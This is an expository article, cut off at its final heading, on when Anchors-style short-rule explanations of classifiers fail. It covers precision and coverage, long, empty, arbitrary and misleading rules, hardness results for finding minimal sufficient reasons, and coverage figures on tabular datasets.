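# When short rules fail to explain a classifier's prediction: long, narrow and misleading anchors

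## What is a short-rule explanation, and what counts as its failure?

A short-rule explanation of a machine-learning classifier's decision names a few features of the input that are enough to keep its decision on that input the same. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. A short-rule explanation is the pair of words {not, bad}. While both words stay in the sentence, the other words can change and the label will almost always remain positive. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used this example to introduce the best-known method for finding such rules. The method is also called Anchors, and a rule that passes its test is called an anchor.

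Anchors needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It feeds in altered versions of the input and compares the outputs, so the classifier can be anything that returns a label, such as a neural network or a forest of decision trees. An older method, LIME, also works this way, but it gives each feature a numerical weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes such methods as ways of dividing the credit for one prediction among the input's features. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had also built LIME, saw that a reader cannot tell which other inputs the weights apply to. In LIME's explanation of the "not bad" sentence, the word "not" counts towards a positive label, and anyone who assumes the same for a sentence containing "not good" will be wrong. A rule makes its range explicit, because it applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions and gives no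 information about the others.

### What makes a rule an anchor

Each condition in a rule is a predicate, such as "married", "age between 28 and 37" or "the word 'bad' is present". A rule holds when all its predicates hold, and its length is the number of predicates. Testing a rule requires a perturbation distribution, which is a way to generate altered versions of the input. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words close in meaning. For a row of a table, they kept the features named in the rule and took the rest from other rows. For a photograph, they kept some patches of the image and covered the rest with a different picture.

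Write x for the input, f for the classifier, and D(z|A) for the distribution of altered inputs z that satisfy the rule A. The precision of the rule is the share of those altered inputs that receive the original label:

prec(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z|A)

A rule is an anchor if it is true of x and its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. For "not" and "bad" to form an anchor, the classifier must label at least 95% of the altered sentences that contain both words as positive.

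Nobody can compute this precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so the method estimates it from a finite sample. The formal requirement is P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the minimum precision the rule must have on altered inputs, and δ is the accepted risk that a lucky sample lets through a rule whose true precision is below τ.

Many rules can meet this requirement for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage, cov(A), which they define as the probability that a sample from the perturbation distribution satisfies A when no predicate is held fixed. The whole task is then:

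maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Raising τ can only strike rules off the list of candidates, so the best attainable coverage stays where it was or falls.

This problem does not include rule length, but maximizing coverage indirectly favors short rules, because adding a predicate can never make a rule apply to more inputs and usually makes it apply to fewer. Two years earlier, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had made length the objective, looking for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 1 − ε. They used length as a stand-in for the effort of reading the rule. The two objectives often agree, but a shorter rule can have less coverage. In a table where most people are American and very few work in fishing, the single predicate "works in fishing" covers fewer people than the pair "American and no capital gains".

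The search also tends to return short rules. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to everything. In each round it extends the surviving candidates by one predicate, estimates the precision of the extended rules and keeps the best few. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the largest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidates per round. By default, the *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* module in Alibi, Seldon's open-source library, keeps one candidate per round and stops at the first rule that passes. With a single candidate, the search cannot undo a poor early choice, so the final rule may contain predicates that a better start would have made unnecessary.

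When the search ends early, the short rule it finds can expose a flaw in the model. One of the classifiers in the 2018 paper answers questions about a photograph. When asked what animal the picture features, it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

### Some rule almost always exists

If a rule fixes every feature of the input, every altered copy is identical to the original, so the rule has a precision of 1 for any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to guarantee that their search terminates, but concede that such a rule is "of little use" because it covers almost nothing. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out that for a restaurant review, it would highlight the entire text. An anchor therefore always exists, and its value depends on how much of the input it leaves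 free.

The guarantee does not extend to tables with numerical columns. Alibi sorts these columns into bins, such as quarters or tenths of the data, and a predicate like "age above 37" specifies only which bins the age can fall in. Even when a rule includes every available predicate, the age can still vary within its range, and the label may change with it, so it is possible that no rule reaches the threshold. In that case, according to Seldon's *Anchors*, the library's guide to the method, the program returns the failing rule with the highest coverage.

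### Coverage has several meanings

Published coverage figures are all numbers between 0 and 1, but researchers have counted different things. The differences are largest for text. By default, the code that accompanies the 2018 paper replaces words with a placeholder rather than with similar words. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability 1/2. A rule of k words therefore holds in a fraction 1/2^k of samples generated with no words held fixed, whatever the words are.

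Lopardo and colleagues give the four-word anchor {great, not, bad, fine} for a positive restaurant review a coverage of 0.12, which is the share of reviews in the corpus that contain all four words. On masked samples, its coverage is 1/16, or about 0.06, and would be the same for the four rarest words in the review. It would rise to 0.41 if a user lowered the masking probability from 0.5 to 0.2, with no change to the rule or the classifier. At a fixed masking probability, masked coverage depends only on the number of words in the anchor, so maximising it is the same as minimising length, as *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) notes.

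For tables, the measures of coverage are more similar. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* computes coverage as the share of training rows that match the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage on perturbed samples, but the results they report for tables count rows of a held-out test set. Since the perturbed rows are drawn from real data, these numbers should roughly agree when the datasets are similar. In their user study, however, coverage means the share of cases in which a participant was willing to make a prediction, which depends on the participant's confidence as well as on the rule.

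A coverage of 0.10 on test rows therefore means that the rule applies to one real case in ten, while 0.10 on masked text means only that the rule has three or four words. Comparing or averaging the two makes no sense.

### Five kinds of failure

A short-rule explanation can fail because the rule is long, applies to almost nothing, is empty, is chosen arbitrarily from many equally good rules, or is short but misleading. These failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

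Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two usual causes of long rules. The input may lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where small changes flip the prediction and many features must be fixed to preserve it, or the training data may be imbalanced. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* illustrates the second cause with a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one low earner, the anchor has two predicates, "separated" and "female", with precision 0.95 and coverage 0.18. For one high earner, the program returns seven predicates: some capital loss, husband, married, older than 37, white, living in the United States, and male. This rule has a coverage of 0.05, and its precision of 0.71 is too low for it to count as an anchor.

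Seldon's explanation is that low earners outnumber high earners by about three to one in the data that supplies the altered rows. The arithmetic supports this, because before any predicate is added, a "low" prediction already holds for roughly three altered rows in four, and a "high" prediction for roughly one in four. The rule for the high earner has to raise precision by about 70 percentage points to reach the threshold, against 20 for the other rule. A long rule can thus result as much from the sampling data as from the classifier.

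A rule's length can also result from the search. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation of the smallest possible size from one that contains nothing superfluous. Lopardo and Garreau tested a toy classifier that illustrates the difference: it labels a review positive if the review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with one of each word, {not, bad} guarantees a positive label, and removing either word loses that guarantee. If only "not" is fixed and the other two words are each masked half the time, the label stays positive in only three copies out of four. But {good} also guarantees the label, with one word instead of two, so a rule from which no word can be removed is not always the shortest.

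Long rules tend to be narrow, as in a near-boundary income prediction that Ribeiro and colleagues present as a limitation of the method. A short rule can also be narrow, because a single rare predicate is enough to make it so. A narrow rule may be correct about the input it explains, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the next input, and helping them do so was the advantage of rules over weights.

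At the other extreme, the explanation can contain no predicates at all. Seldon's search code tests the empty rule first, and returns it if altered inputs keep the original label often enough with nothing held fixed. The empty rule has a coverage of 1. Seldon notes that empty rules are typical of very imbalanced datasets. If a fraud detector passes 97% of transactions as legitimate, the empty rule has a precision of about 0.97 for each of those transactions. That meets the threshold of 0.95, so the explanation mentions no fields, even though the detector may use a dozen to pick out the other 3%. Predictions of the rare class in such data tend to get long rules instead.

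An arbitrary choice between rules is harder to notice, because the rule shown looks fine. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a review where either {"Tastes", "good"} or {"Tastes", "refreshing"} is enough to determine the label.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that many explainers return only one such set. A user who sees the first is not told that the second exists. Lopardo and colleagues analyse an idealised version of Anchors that examines every possible rule. It keeps the shortest rules that pass, then the most precise among those, and breaks any remaining tie at random. Two users with the same review and the same classifier could therefore receive different explanations, both valid.

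A short rule can also be correct but misleading. Given a review containing "good", "not" and "bad", Lopardo and Garreau found that Anchors returns {good} for their toy classifier, as it does for a simpler classifier that checks only for "good". The rule is true in both cases. But a reader who concludes that the label depends on "good" will be wrong about the toy classifier, because "not" and "bad" would produce the same label without it. LIME, by contrast, gives weight to all three words.

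Rules can also mislead by conflicting with each other. Two anchors for different predictions may both apply to one input, and then at least one is wrong about it. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts possible but unlikely, partly because each anchor must have high precision. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on three tabular datasets with four types of model and found conflicting anchors in every case. Conflicts can occur despite high precision because a threshold of 0.95 allows each rule to fail on one altered input in twenty, and the inputs that both rules cover can be among those exceptions.

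In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the labels that the classifier could give to a random sample of inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that anchors are uninformative when the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, and informative when the tree's depth is small. Intuitively, a rule with precision below 1 permits exceptions, and a deep enough tree can place them anywhere, so any few new inputs could be exceptions. The standard is strict because it counts which labels remain possible and ignores how probable they are. If an anchor has precision 0.97, the next matching input drawn from the same distribution will probably get the same label, though this is not guaranteed for any particular input.

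## When does no short rule exist?

When Anchors returns a long rule, there may be no shorter rule for that input, or the search may have missed one. Finding out requires checking every shorter rule, which is infeasible for a large neural network but can be done by hand for simple functions of yes-or-no features.

Suppose an input x has d features, each 0 or 1, and the classifier f returns 0 or 1. A rule fixes a set S of features at their values in x, and a fair coin toss sets each remaining feature to produce an altered input z. The precision of S is then the fraction of the 2^(d−|S|) possible inputs z for which f(z) = f(x). Coin tosses are a crude model of tabular data, but they match how Anchors masks words in a text by default. In both cases, a rule with k predicates has coverage 2^(−k), so every long rule is also narrow.

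### Rules with a guarantee

If S has a precision of exactly 1, it is a sufficient reason for the prediction, so changing the other features cannot change the prediction. A δ-sufficient reason only needs a precision of at least δ. An anchor with a threshold of 0.95 is meant to be a 0.95-sufficient reason, but the algorithm estimates its precision by sampling instead of using an exact count. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes anchors as heuristic approximations of sufficient reasons.

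A sufficient reason is irreducible, or an abductive explanation, if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. An irreducible reason, such as {not, bad} in the toy review classifier, need not be the smallest one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) calls the smallest a minimum-size explanation. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) points out that a function of d features can have a sufficient reason with one feature and an irreducible one with d − 1. An example is a function that returns 1 if z₁ is 1, or if all the other features are. When every feature is 1, z₁ alone guarantees the output, and so do the other d − 1 features together. With 50 features, a program that stops when it can drop nothing more might return 49 predicates when one would be enough.

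Complexity theorists call a sufficient reason a certificate, and the size of the smallest one for x is the certificate complexity of f at x. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) defines the certificate complexity of the whole function as the largest value over all inputs, while Blanc and colleagues use the average. The largest and average values can differ greatly, even for very simple functions.

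### Conjunction, majority and parity

A conjunction returns 1 only when k particular features are all 1. For an input where all k are 1, a rule that fixes them all has a precision of 1, and a rule that leaves any of them free has a precision of at most 1/2. A rule must therefore fix all k to reach 0.95, so the shortest rule is the conjunction itself. Its length doesn't depend on the number of other features, so it is short if k is 3 and long if k is 20.

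The output 0 is much easier to explain, because any one of the k features at 0 guarantees it. If k is at least 5, even the empty rule passes, since a random input gives 0 with probability at least 1 − 2^(−5), or about 0.97. The certificate complexity of a conjunction of 20 features is therefore 20 for about one input in a million and 1 for the rest, so its average is barely above 1 even though its maximum is 20. The fraud detector follows the same pattern, with empty rules for ordinary transactions and long ones for suspicious transactions.

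A majority vote spreads the decision more thinly. Let f return 1 when at least 51 of 101 features are 1, and let x have exactly 51 ones. A guarantee must fix all 51, because if only 50 are fixed, the other features could all come up 0. For a rule that fixes m of the ones, the remaining 101 − m coin tosses must supply at least 51 − m more:

precision(m) = P(Binomial(101 − m, 1/2) ≥ 51 − m)

| Ones fixed | Precision | Coverage |
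|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | 0.947 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 27 | 0.999 | 1 in 134 million |
| 51 | 1 | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Fixing a zero would only lower the precision, so the shortest rule at 95% has 16 predicates. Accepting some exceptions cuts the length by more than two thirds, but 16 predicates are still a lot to read, and the rule applies to only one random input in 65,536. The rule is also arbitrary, since any 16 of the 51 ones would do, and there are about seven trillion ways to pick them.

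The rule's length here does not depend on how close the input is to the decision boundary, which is one of the usual explanations for long rules. The input x wins its vote by the smallest possible margin, but an input with 101 ones would also need 16 predicates. Coin tosses set the free features regardless of their values in x, so the rule's precision depends only on how many ones it fixes. For larger votes, the length needed for 95% precision is roughly 1.6 times the square root of the number of features. With 10,001 features, that is about 160 predicates, while guaranteeing the prediction takes 5,001.

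Majority is a linear classifier with equal weights. When the weights are unequal, a very short rule can be enough for high precision. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the classifier returns 1 when the total reaches 1,250. A guarantee needs the first feature and any 250 others. The first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because 999 coin tosses for the other features will almost never produce fewer than 250 ones. A reader would surely prefer that single predicate to the 251 needed for a guarantee. The paper also proves that, at any precision level δ, there are linear classifiers for which a slightly higher δ multiplies the required rule length by nearly the square root of the number of features.

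For parity, relaxing the guarantee does not allow a shorter rule. Let f return 1 when the number of ones among all d features is odd. If the rule leaves even one feature free, that feature's coin toss decides the output, so the precision is exactly 1/2. The precision is 1 once the rule fixes every feature. A threshold of 0.51 therefore requires all d predicates, just as a guarantee does.

### When the search misses a short rule

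Now suppose the classifier has 50 features but computes the parity of only three of them. A rule that fixes those three has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/8, so it is an excellent anchor. But every rule that leaves out at least one of the three has a precision of 1/2, including all 50 rules with a single predicate. A search that builds rules one predicate at a time, keeping those with the highest precision, therefore can't tell which predicates to keep, because the differences between their estimated precisions are only sampling noise.

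A search that keeps one candidate per round adds features at random until it has two of the three relevant features. In the next round, adding the third raises the precision from 1/2 to 1, and the search stops with an average of between 26 and 27 predicates. Keeping ten candidates per round, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, helps only a little. The search can find the three-predicate rule in the third round only if it kept a pair of relevant features in the second. Only 3 of the 1,225 possible pairs qualify, so if noise determines which ten pairs are kept, the chance of keeping one of them is at most 2.5%.

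Blanc and colleagues raised this objection to Anchors using a classifier that computes the parity of two unknown features. Every input has a certificate of size two, but the greedy search may include all d − 2 irrelevant features. They add that similar functions defeat the version of the search that keeps several candidates. A user who receives such a long rule cannot tell it from the rule of a classifier that actually needs 26 features.

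Few trained classifiers will contain exact parity. Milder versions are more plausible, such as two features that may matter only in combination, like "not" and "bad" in a review. The search has trouble finding a good rule whenever each of its features looks useless on its own.

### Adding a predicate can lower precision

Adding conditions to a rule that permits exceptions can make it less reliable. This cannot happen when the rule guarantees the prediction, because a sufficient reason remains sufficient when more features are fixed.

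Suppose a bank approves a loan unless it is both large and unsecured. Let z₁ = 1 for a large loan and z₂ = 1 for a secured one, so that f = (not z₁) or z₂. An applicant requests a large, secured loan, x = (1, 1), and the bank approves it. With nothing fixed, three of the four combinations lead to approval, so the empty rule has a precision of 3/4. Fixing "large loan" lowers the precision to 1/2, because approval then depends on whether the loan is secured. Fixing "secured" raises it to 1. Both predicates are true of the applicant, but "large loan" counts against approval.

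Adding a predicate to a rule with a precision of 0.95 can lower its precision sharply, because the new predicate can select the part of the rule's range where the exceptions lie. Precision can fall to 0.90 if the predicate holds for half of the altered inputs that the rule covers, and to about 0.17 if it holds for only 6% of them. Someone who applies the rule "married and over 37" to a self-employed person who meets both conditions may therefore be relying on a rule that is rarely correct for that group.

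This also causes problems for the obvious way of shortening a rule, which is to start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time while the rule still passes. The method works when the rule must guarantee the prediction. In that case, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes, it reaches an irreducible set after a number of checks proportional to the number of features. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows how it fails when the required precision is below 1. The paper's example amounts to a decision tree on three features that returns 0 when exactly two of them are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the threshold is 5/8. Freeing any one feature lowers the precision from 1 to 1/2, so the method stops and returns all three features, even though the empty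 rule has a precision of 5/8 and would have passed.

This problem is milder for linear classifiers, but it still occurs. In a five-feature example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, fixing one helpful feature gives a precision of 1/2, and also fixing one that counts against the prediction lowers it to 3/8. However, they prove that removing features one at a time is reliable for linear classifiers when the features vary independently, because if no single feature can be removed, no group can be either.

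*Unifying Formal Explanations* fixes the same set of features for every input, each at that input's own values, and averages the resulting precisions. This average never falls when the set grows, although the precision for a single input can. In the loan example, the average is 0.625 for the empty set, since three quarters of applications are approvals with a precision of 3/4 and the rest are refusals with a precision of 1/4. Fixing the size of the loan raises the average to 0.75, even though it lowers the precision for the applicant with the large, secured loan. Removing features one at a time is therefore a sound way to find an irreducible set for the classifier as a whole, but not for a single prediction, which is what an anchor is supposed to explain.

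### How hard is it to find the shortest rule?

There are limits to what even a better search can guarantee. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied classifiers in the form of logical circuits, which neural networks can imitate. They proved that, for δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a given input has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. The problem is hard because there are very many sets of features to search through, and calculating the exact precision of even one set requires counting a huge number of altered inputs.

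Sampling removes most of the second difficulty, but not the search through sets. By the bound that Wäldchen and colleagues use, 879 random inputs are enough to tell a precision of 0.95 from one below 0.90 with an error probability of at most a third, and more samples can make that probability as small as needed. Even if a program may ignore precisions between two such thresholds, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it cannot efficiently approximate the size of the smallest set to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α > 0, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. A program that returns all d features gives a set at most d times larger than the smallest one, and the theorem rules out any efficient program with a much better guarantee.

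The proof shows why a long rule is hard to interpret. It starts from the SAT problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Nobody knows an efficient general method for this. Wäldchen and colleagues build a classifier that returns 1 if the formula is true or if every feature in a long extra list is 1. Each variable has its own block of features and counts as true only when every feature in the block is 1. The input to explain has every feature set to 1.

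If some assignment satisfies the formula, a short rule exists. It fixes the blocks of the variables that should be true and leaves the other blocks to the coin tosses, which will almost certainly put a 0 in each. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only the extra list can produce a 1, and a rule must fix nearly all of it. An efficient program that could always tell whether a short rule exists would therefore solve SAT.

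Sufficient reasons can be hard to compute even for simple classifiers. For decision trees, an irreducible sufficient reason is easy to compute, but the smallest one is not. Arenas and colleagues prove that once exceptions are allowed, no efficient algorithm that must handle any δ can find even an irreducible set, unless P = NP. Finding the smallest set is hard for every fixed δ. Both results hold even when the inputs are coin tosses, so the difficulty does not depend on complicated data.

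Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, extends the approximation result to trees, under the slightly stronger assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. With 10,000 features and his error parameter set to 1/4, one kind of tree has a rule with at most 10 features and a precision of 75%. In the other kind, any rule with a precision of even 25% has at least 9,990 features. No efficient algorithm can reliably tell such trees apart as the number of features grows.

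Replacing the coin tosses with real data doesn't help either. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that, for neural networks and ensembles of trees, finding an irreducible set for one prediction remains NP-hard when the altered inputs come from a fixed dataset. For the smallest set, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation, even if the dataset has a single row. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva note in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* that if the explanation has to hold without exception, but only on a fixed sample, an irreducible set is easy to find but finding the smallest is still NP-hard.

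These theorems concern the worst case, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice. Arenas and colleagues translated the search on decision trees into SAT, ran solvers on it, and tested this on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits. They also identified trees for which efficient algorithms exist, including trees in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, and monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive prediction negative. For monotone trees, an irreducible set is easy to find at any δ.

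For linear classifiers with coin-toss features, Subercaseaux and colleagues can find a rule close to the shortest. They rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction and add them from the top. This order is optimal, so they only need to find where to stop, which they can do by sampling if the user accepts a δ slightly different from the one requested. The same ranking explains why 16 ones were the best choice for the majority vote. The method is efficient in theory, but Subercaseaux and colleagues concede that 500 features already require a lot of computation at fairly modest accuracy settings.

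### A guarantee for most inputs

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by weakening the requirements. Their algorithm treats the classifier as a black box and may fail on a small share of inputs. They bound the size of its rules in terms of the function's average certificate complexity instead of the size of the smallest rule for the particular input. Let C be that average, ε the accepted error of a rule, and δ the accepted share of failures (here δ is not a precision). For binary features and uniformly random inputs, the algorithm returns, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, a rule with error at most ε and size polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size bound does not depend on d, and the running time is polynomial in d.

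The algorithm uses a link between certificates and decision trees. Any path through a decision tree gives a sufficient reason for the tree's output, so a shallow tree always has short rules. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* cites earlier work showing that a path can still contain arbitrarily many superfluous features. Clifford Smyth proved an approximate converse: if most inputs have small certificates, some fairly shallow tree agrees with the function on almost all inputs. The whole tree may be too large to write down, but explaining one input requires only one path. Blanc and colleagues compute that path feature by feature, then check that the resulting rule is precise enough.

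The algorithm chooses the next feature using noise sensitivity instead of precision. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn with some small probability. Take the parity of three features out of 50, and redraw each feature with probability 0.1. The output changes 13.6% of the time. Fixing one of the three relevant features reduces this to 9.5%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 13.6%. Unlike precision, noise sensitivity distinguishes relevant features from irrelevant ones from the first step, so the algorithm can find all three.

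It is less clear how much the theorem helps in practice, because the bounds in its proof allow the rule size to grow with 1/ε to the thirtieth power. At an error of ε = 0.05, that factor alone is about 10^39, far more than the number of features in any dataset. The theorem shows that irrelevant features need not lengthen the rules, but it does not guarantee a rule of ten predicates rather than thirty. Blanc and colleagues say its main limitation is that it covers only binary features and uniform inputs.

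The exempted inputs may also be the important ones. In the construction of Wäldchen and colleagues, the hard input is a single point with every feature at 1, which random sampling would practically never produce. An algorithm guaranteed to succeed on 99% of inputs can fail on that point and still meet its guarantee. Fraud alerts and rare diagnoses are also uncommon, and are often the predictions that most need explaining.

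### What the number of features does by itself

Short rules can exist even when a dataset has thousands of columns. If a classifier uses only five of them, fixing those five guarantees every prediction. Similarly, a single keyword can determine the label of a very long document.

Most possible classifiers nonetheless have no short rules. Suppose a classifier has 50 binary features and a coin toss decides its output for each of the 2^50 possible inputs. A rule that leaves six features free covers 64 inputs, and at least 61 of them must share the original label for a precision of 0.95. Any one input has about 16 million such rules, but the chance that at least one of them reaches that precision is less than one in ten million. The shortest rule would almost certainly fix 45 features or more. Trained classifiers have shorter rules because they are far from random, and how much shorter depends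 on how they spread the decision over their features. For example, a conjunction of three features has a rule that people can use, but a majority vote of 101 features does not, although both are simple to describe.

Dependence between features can shorten rules further. In an example from *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, an unemployed person cannot have a salary above $50,000, so a rule that requires a salary above that amount doesn't also need to require employment. In the extreme case where 101 voters always agree, one vote is enough to determine the majority. Dependence shortens rules only if the altered inputs preserve it. A program that draws each feature separately will test the rule on people who could not exist, and the rule may need extra predicates to exclude them.

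Irrelevant features always enlarge the search. There are 19,600 ways to choose three features out of 50, and about 166 million out of 1,000. For the parity of three features, the three-predicate rule is equally good in both cases, but the greedy search that returned about 26 predicates with 50 features would return about 500 with 1,000.

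## How long and how narrow do rules become on tabular data?

Parity and a 101-way vote are artificial examples. For classifiers trained on real tables, researchers have to measure rule length, and the averages they report range from one predicate to 142. These averages depend on the classifier, the balance of the classes, the precision threshold and how the software bins numerical columns.

### A prediction near the boundary

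Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate overly specific anchors with a case from the adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The person is a married white man in his late twenties or thirties. He finished high school, has a blue-collar job in the private sector, works no more than 40 hours a week and has no capital gains. The classifier gives a probability of 0.57 that he earns more than $50,000.

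The anchor fixes nine of the twelve features: country, capital loss, race, relationship ("husband"), marital status, age range, sex, education and occupation. A reader can infer that the case lies near the decision boundary, where, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, almost any change flips the prediction. But the rule doesn't rank its nine predicates, so the reader can't tell which matter most. It is also too narrow to help explain anyone else's prediction.

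The three features left free are the type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours. No capital gains and ordinary hours probably count against a high income, so replacing them with other people's values rarely changes the prediction. Some of the nine predicates look redundant, since a husband is already married and male. They may be included because fixing only "husband" allows altered rows in which the husband is female or has never married, and the classifier may label those rows differently.

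Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear explanation from LIME may be preferable in such cases, because its weights can give some insight into the model. They caution that users may still generalise wrongly from the weights.

This example differs from the majority vote, where an input that barely won needed no more predicates than a unanimous one because all votes counted equally. In income data, some features can matter far more than others. A large capital gain might almost determine a prediction by itself, but if a man reaches 0.57 through many small advantages, his anchor has to fix most of them.

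### Coverage on three standard datasets

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how widely anchors apply on average. Besides the adult data, they used records of released prisoners, to predict who would be rearrested, and loans from the Lending Club website, to predict which would go bad. They trained three classifiers on each dataset, generated an anchor for every row of a validation set, and counted the share of separate test rows to which each anchor applied. Their averages from 2018 are a useful baseline:

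| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Adult | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Lending | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

On the recidivism data, the neural network's anchors applied on average to about one former prisoner in ninety. Anchors on the lending data covered a much larger share of cases, probably because a single feature often decides the outcome. For the boosted trees, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan.

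Other methods also cover fewer rows when they must be highly precise. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied LIME's weights to new rows only when the result passed a cutoff. The researchers tuned this cutoff on the test data so that LIME matched the precision of anchors. LIME then covered more rows than anchors in five of the nine combinations, including about twice as many on the adult data, and fewer in the other four. The comparison favours LIME because no real user could tune the cutoff this way, but it shows that anchors do not always cover as many rows as is possible at their level of precision.

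The anchors paper addresses the low average coverage by showing users several anchors that together cover as many validation rows as possible. For the boosted trees on the recidivism data, ten anchors covered about half of the test rows. Ten anchors of average width would cover at most 48% even without any overlap, so the selection must favour unusually wide ones. The set is useful as an overview of the model, but a prisoner who wants to know about his own prediction still needs the anchor for his case, however narrow it is.

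Some rules are much longer than average. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* repeated these experiments, added a random forest, and found that each model's longest anchor had 12 to 17 conditions on the recidivism data, 14 to 16 on lending and 13 or 14 on adult. The adult data has only twelve features, so some must appear in more than one condition. The paper defines a condition as one comparison of a feature with a value, so "age between 28 and 37" counts as two conditions, above 28 and at most 37.

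In the near-boundary example, age and weekly hours are the only adult features given as numerical ranges. Capital gains and losses have named levels such as "none" and "low". If the replication used the same format, a rule that fixes all twelve features has at most 14 conditions, since each range can need two. The longest adult anchors, for the boosted trees and the neural network, would then be the trivial rule that fixes every feature.

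### How bins limit a rule

A rule can divide a numerical feature only at the edges of its bins. If the bins for age have edges at 28, 37 and 48, and the classifier changes its output at 33, no rule can express that change. The edges usually come from the distribution of the data, so "age between 28 and 37" in a rule doesn't mean that the classifier treats people differently once they turn 38.

Bins can also produce conditions that make little sense. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, show an anchor for a boosted-tree model of the adult data that includes the condition "Occupation ≤ 3.00". The software had treated the occupations' code numbers as a scale, so the condition groups whichever jobs have low numbers. A reader needs the list of codes to identify them.

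Results in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) suggest how much bins can reduce coverage, the share of sampled validation rows that satisfy a rule. The experiments used Anchors and PyXAI to explain single decision trees. PyXAI is a library that computes sufficient reasons from a tree's exact split points. The table below shows six of the fourteen datasets.

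| Dataset | Features (categorical) | Anchors: conditions | Anchors: coverage | Sufficient reasons: conditions | Sufficient reasons: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 16 (16) | 1.22 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.48 |
| Chess endgames | 36 (36) | 2.62 | 0.17 | 3.66 | 0.15 |
| Car ratings | 6 (6) | 2.20 | 0.21 | 3.07 | 0.21 |
| Kidney disease | 24 (13) | 1.69 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| Autism screening | 20 (18) | 1.55 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
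| Radar returns | 34 (0) | 2.85 | 0.04 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

On the first three datasets, which have only categorical features, the two methods cover about the same share of rows. On the radar data, where every feature is numerical, the sufficient reasons use only slightly more conditions than the anchors but cover eleven times as many rows, and they come with a guarantee. A tree can split a column at one point and put most of the rows on one side, while a condition based on a bin may apply to only a few rows.

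In the autism data, the tree has a single split, so one condition guarantees each prediction. That condition covers 62% of rows on average, while the anchors have more conditions and cover 11%. The tree probably splits on one of the two numerical columns, because Anchors could easily have expressed a split on a yes-or-no column.

The experiments did not isolate the effect of bins, and the pattern has exceptions. In a table of Taiwanese credit-card clients, for example, 13 of the 23 features are numerical, yet anchors covered 52% of rows, compared with 61% for the sufficient reasons.

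### Slanted boundaries

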